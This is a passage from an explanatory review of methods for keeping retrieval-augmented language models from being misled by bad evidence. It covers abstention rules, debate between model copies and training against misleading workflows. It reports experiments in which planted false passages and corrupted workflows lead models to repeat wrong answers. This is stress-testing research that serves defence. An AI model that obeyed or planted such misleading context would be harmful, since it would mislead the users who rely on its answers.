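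The large models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, so rejecting every such context would be too strict. Sometimes the models already knew the answer, and sometimes a partial passage filled the one gap in what they knew. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, uses both to predict how likely the answer is to be wrong, and the system withholds the answer if that risk is too high.

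This method withholds the answer rather than the evidence, so it can prevent a wrong answer but can't restore the right one the model would have given alone. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, it raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2 to 10% compared with using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, Gemini gained over five points when the system answered about 70% of the questions. The other 30% went unanswered, probably including some that the model would have got right only because of the passage.

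Sufficiency labels depend only on the question and the passage, so a developer who changes models can keep them but must refit the regression. For Gemma on one set of multi-step questions, the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight, and the combined method did no better than confidence alone.

### Asking the model to abstain

A simpler approach is to tell the model to abstain when the evidence is inadequate. Setiawan (2026) tested this on Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. When none of the five passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the time. When one of the five contained a planted false answer, they answered 41.6% of the time on average, ranging from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions.

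Setiawan compared five approaches. The first three use only a prompt. The last two also ask the model for a closed-book answer and abstain if the evidence conflicts with it. One of these judges conflict by comparing the closed-book answer with the answer the model gives using the evidence, and the other has another model check each passage. The middle column covers questions that the model got right from good passages under the plain abstention instruction, so the entry for that instruction is zero.

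| Approach | Answered with a misleading passage | Right answers withheld with good passages | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the passages | 58.2% | 0.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if they are insufficient | 41.6% | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 5.3% | 78.5% |
| Compare with closed-book answer | 13.3% | 49.8% | 33.4% |
| Check passages against closed-book answer | 14.0% | 31.0% | 54.7% |

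Across all five approaches, the models gave 2,350 answers when supplied with a misleading passage. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were right. So few were right partly because the models could answer only 12.0% of these questions correctly without passages. They could still have abstained, but they were asked to judge whether the passages contained enough information, and a fluent false passage contains enough to produce an answer.

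Even the plain abstention instruction made the models decline 378 questions that they had answered from good passages, and about 173 of those answers had been correct.

Comparing the evidence with a closed-book answer loses far more correct answers, because the system abstains whenever the two disagree. This prevents errors when a false passage contradicts something the model knows, but it also blocks passages that would correct the model's confident mistakes. It still misses false passages that match the model's own mistakes, which are the ones a model is most likely to accept.

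How well these checks work also depends heavily on the model. When Llama was given misleading passages on Natural Questions, comparing answers cut its response rate from 74.3% to 10.4%. On HotpotQA, Phi's rate fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%, because Phi declined to give a closed-book answer 95% of the time and so left little to compare. A developer who reuses the same prompt and cutoffs with a new model therefore can't count on the same protection.

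Measuring the model's confidence after it has read the evidence may not solve this either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that standard measures of uncertainty may not rise when the evidence conflicts with the answer.

### A debate between a model with the passage and one without

When a passage and a model disagree, a system could try to find out which is right. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, set up a debate between two copies of a model. One reads the passage and defends it, while the other sees only the question and argues from its training. A third copy judges whether the passage is reasonable. If it is, the system gives the passage's answer. If not, the system gives the model's closed-book answer, produced without the passage, when the model's confidence is at least 0.90, and otherwise abstains.

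They tested this on 600 questions from ClashEval, half with correct passages and half with altered ones. The table compares the debate with an ordinary prompt containing four worked examples. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of passages must be wrong before the debate improves overall accuracy.

| Model | Correct passages, ordinary prompt | Correct passages, debate | Altered passages, ordinary prompt | Altered passages, debate | Break-even share of wrong passages |
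|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.3% | 95.7% | 9.0% | 29.7% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 94.7% | 42.3% | 54.5% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.7% | 95.3% | 16.3% | 49.9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 43.0% | 47.9% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 98.7% | 95.0% | 9.7% | 28.4% | 17% |

With half the passages wrong, the debate improved overall accuracy for four of the five models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did slightly worse, because it lost more accuracy with correct passages than it gained with altered ones. Few real collections are half wrong, and if only 5% of the passages were wrong, the debate would lower the accuracy of all five models.

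The system's settings also affect how much it relies on the passage. In a simpler debate format where the judge could read the passage, more rounds favoured the passage whether or not it was correct. Between one round and five, Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 24.7% with altered passages and rose from 61.7% to 99.3% with correct ones.

The confidence cutoff of 0.90 may carry over better. In all five models, at least 88% of the answers above it concerned facts that the model recalled reliably. Claude's developer doesn't expose word probabilities, so for the Claude models the researchers used agreement among repeated answers instead. A developer would still have to test the number of rounds and the overall effect on each new model. Debate is also slow. A five-round version took about seven hours to answer 600 questions on three high-end graphics processors, or roughly 42 seconds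 per question.

### Training a model to rely on guidance selectively

All these systems either make the decision outside the model or try to prompt the model into deciding well. Training could instead change how the model responds to evidence. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with workflows, which are lists of steps for completing a task. They first gave three recent models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2) good and misleading workflows for mathematics, programming, web search and office tools. Good workflows helped in eight of the 12 pairings of model and task, while misleading ones hurt in all 12, by 2.3 to 43.3 points.

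They then trained two smaller open models. They first fine-tuned each model on misleading workflows paired with successful solutions, so it learned to succeed despite the guidance. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing the task, again with only misleading workflows. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics and Qwen3.5-9B on a simulated shopping site.

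| Task and training | No workflow | Good workflow | Misleading workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before training | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Mathematics, fine-tuning | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Mathematics, both stages | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| Shopping, before training | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| Shopping, fine-tuning | 30.8% | 33.6% | 30.2% |
| Shopping, both stages | 32.0% | 34.8% | 30.8% |

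Fine-tuning greatly reduced the harm from misleading workflows, but it also removed most of the benefit of good ones. A good workflow raised the mathematics score by 13.3 points before training and lowered it by 3.3 points afterwards. The loss isn't surprising, since a model that ignores all guidance fits the training examples just as well as one that ignores only bad guidance. Reinforcement learning restored about half the benefit on mathematics and none on shopping. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points, and the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

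Training has to be repeated for each new model, and the balance it produces may differ, as it did between these two. The benefits of training carried over somewhat to other kinds of guidance. When four copies of a model discussed mathematics problems over 150 rounds, the untrained copies corrected two wrong answers in response to the others and changed two right answers to wrong ones. After fine-tuning, they corrected 11 answers and made one wrong. After both stages of training, they corrected five and made three wrong.

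The effect was weaker when the models received notes from memory and tools for checking them. Fine-tuning raised accuracy with corrupted notes from 10.0% to 14.4%, but the fine-tuned model still did better with no notes, scoring 28.9%.
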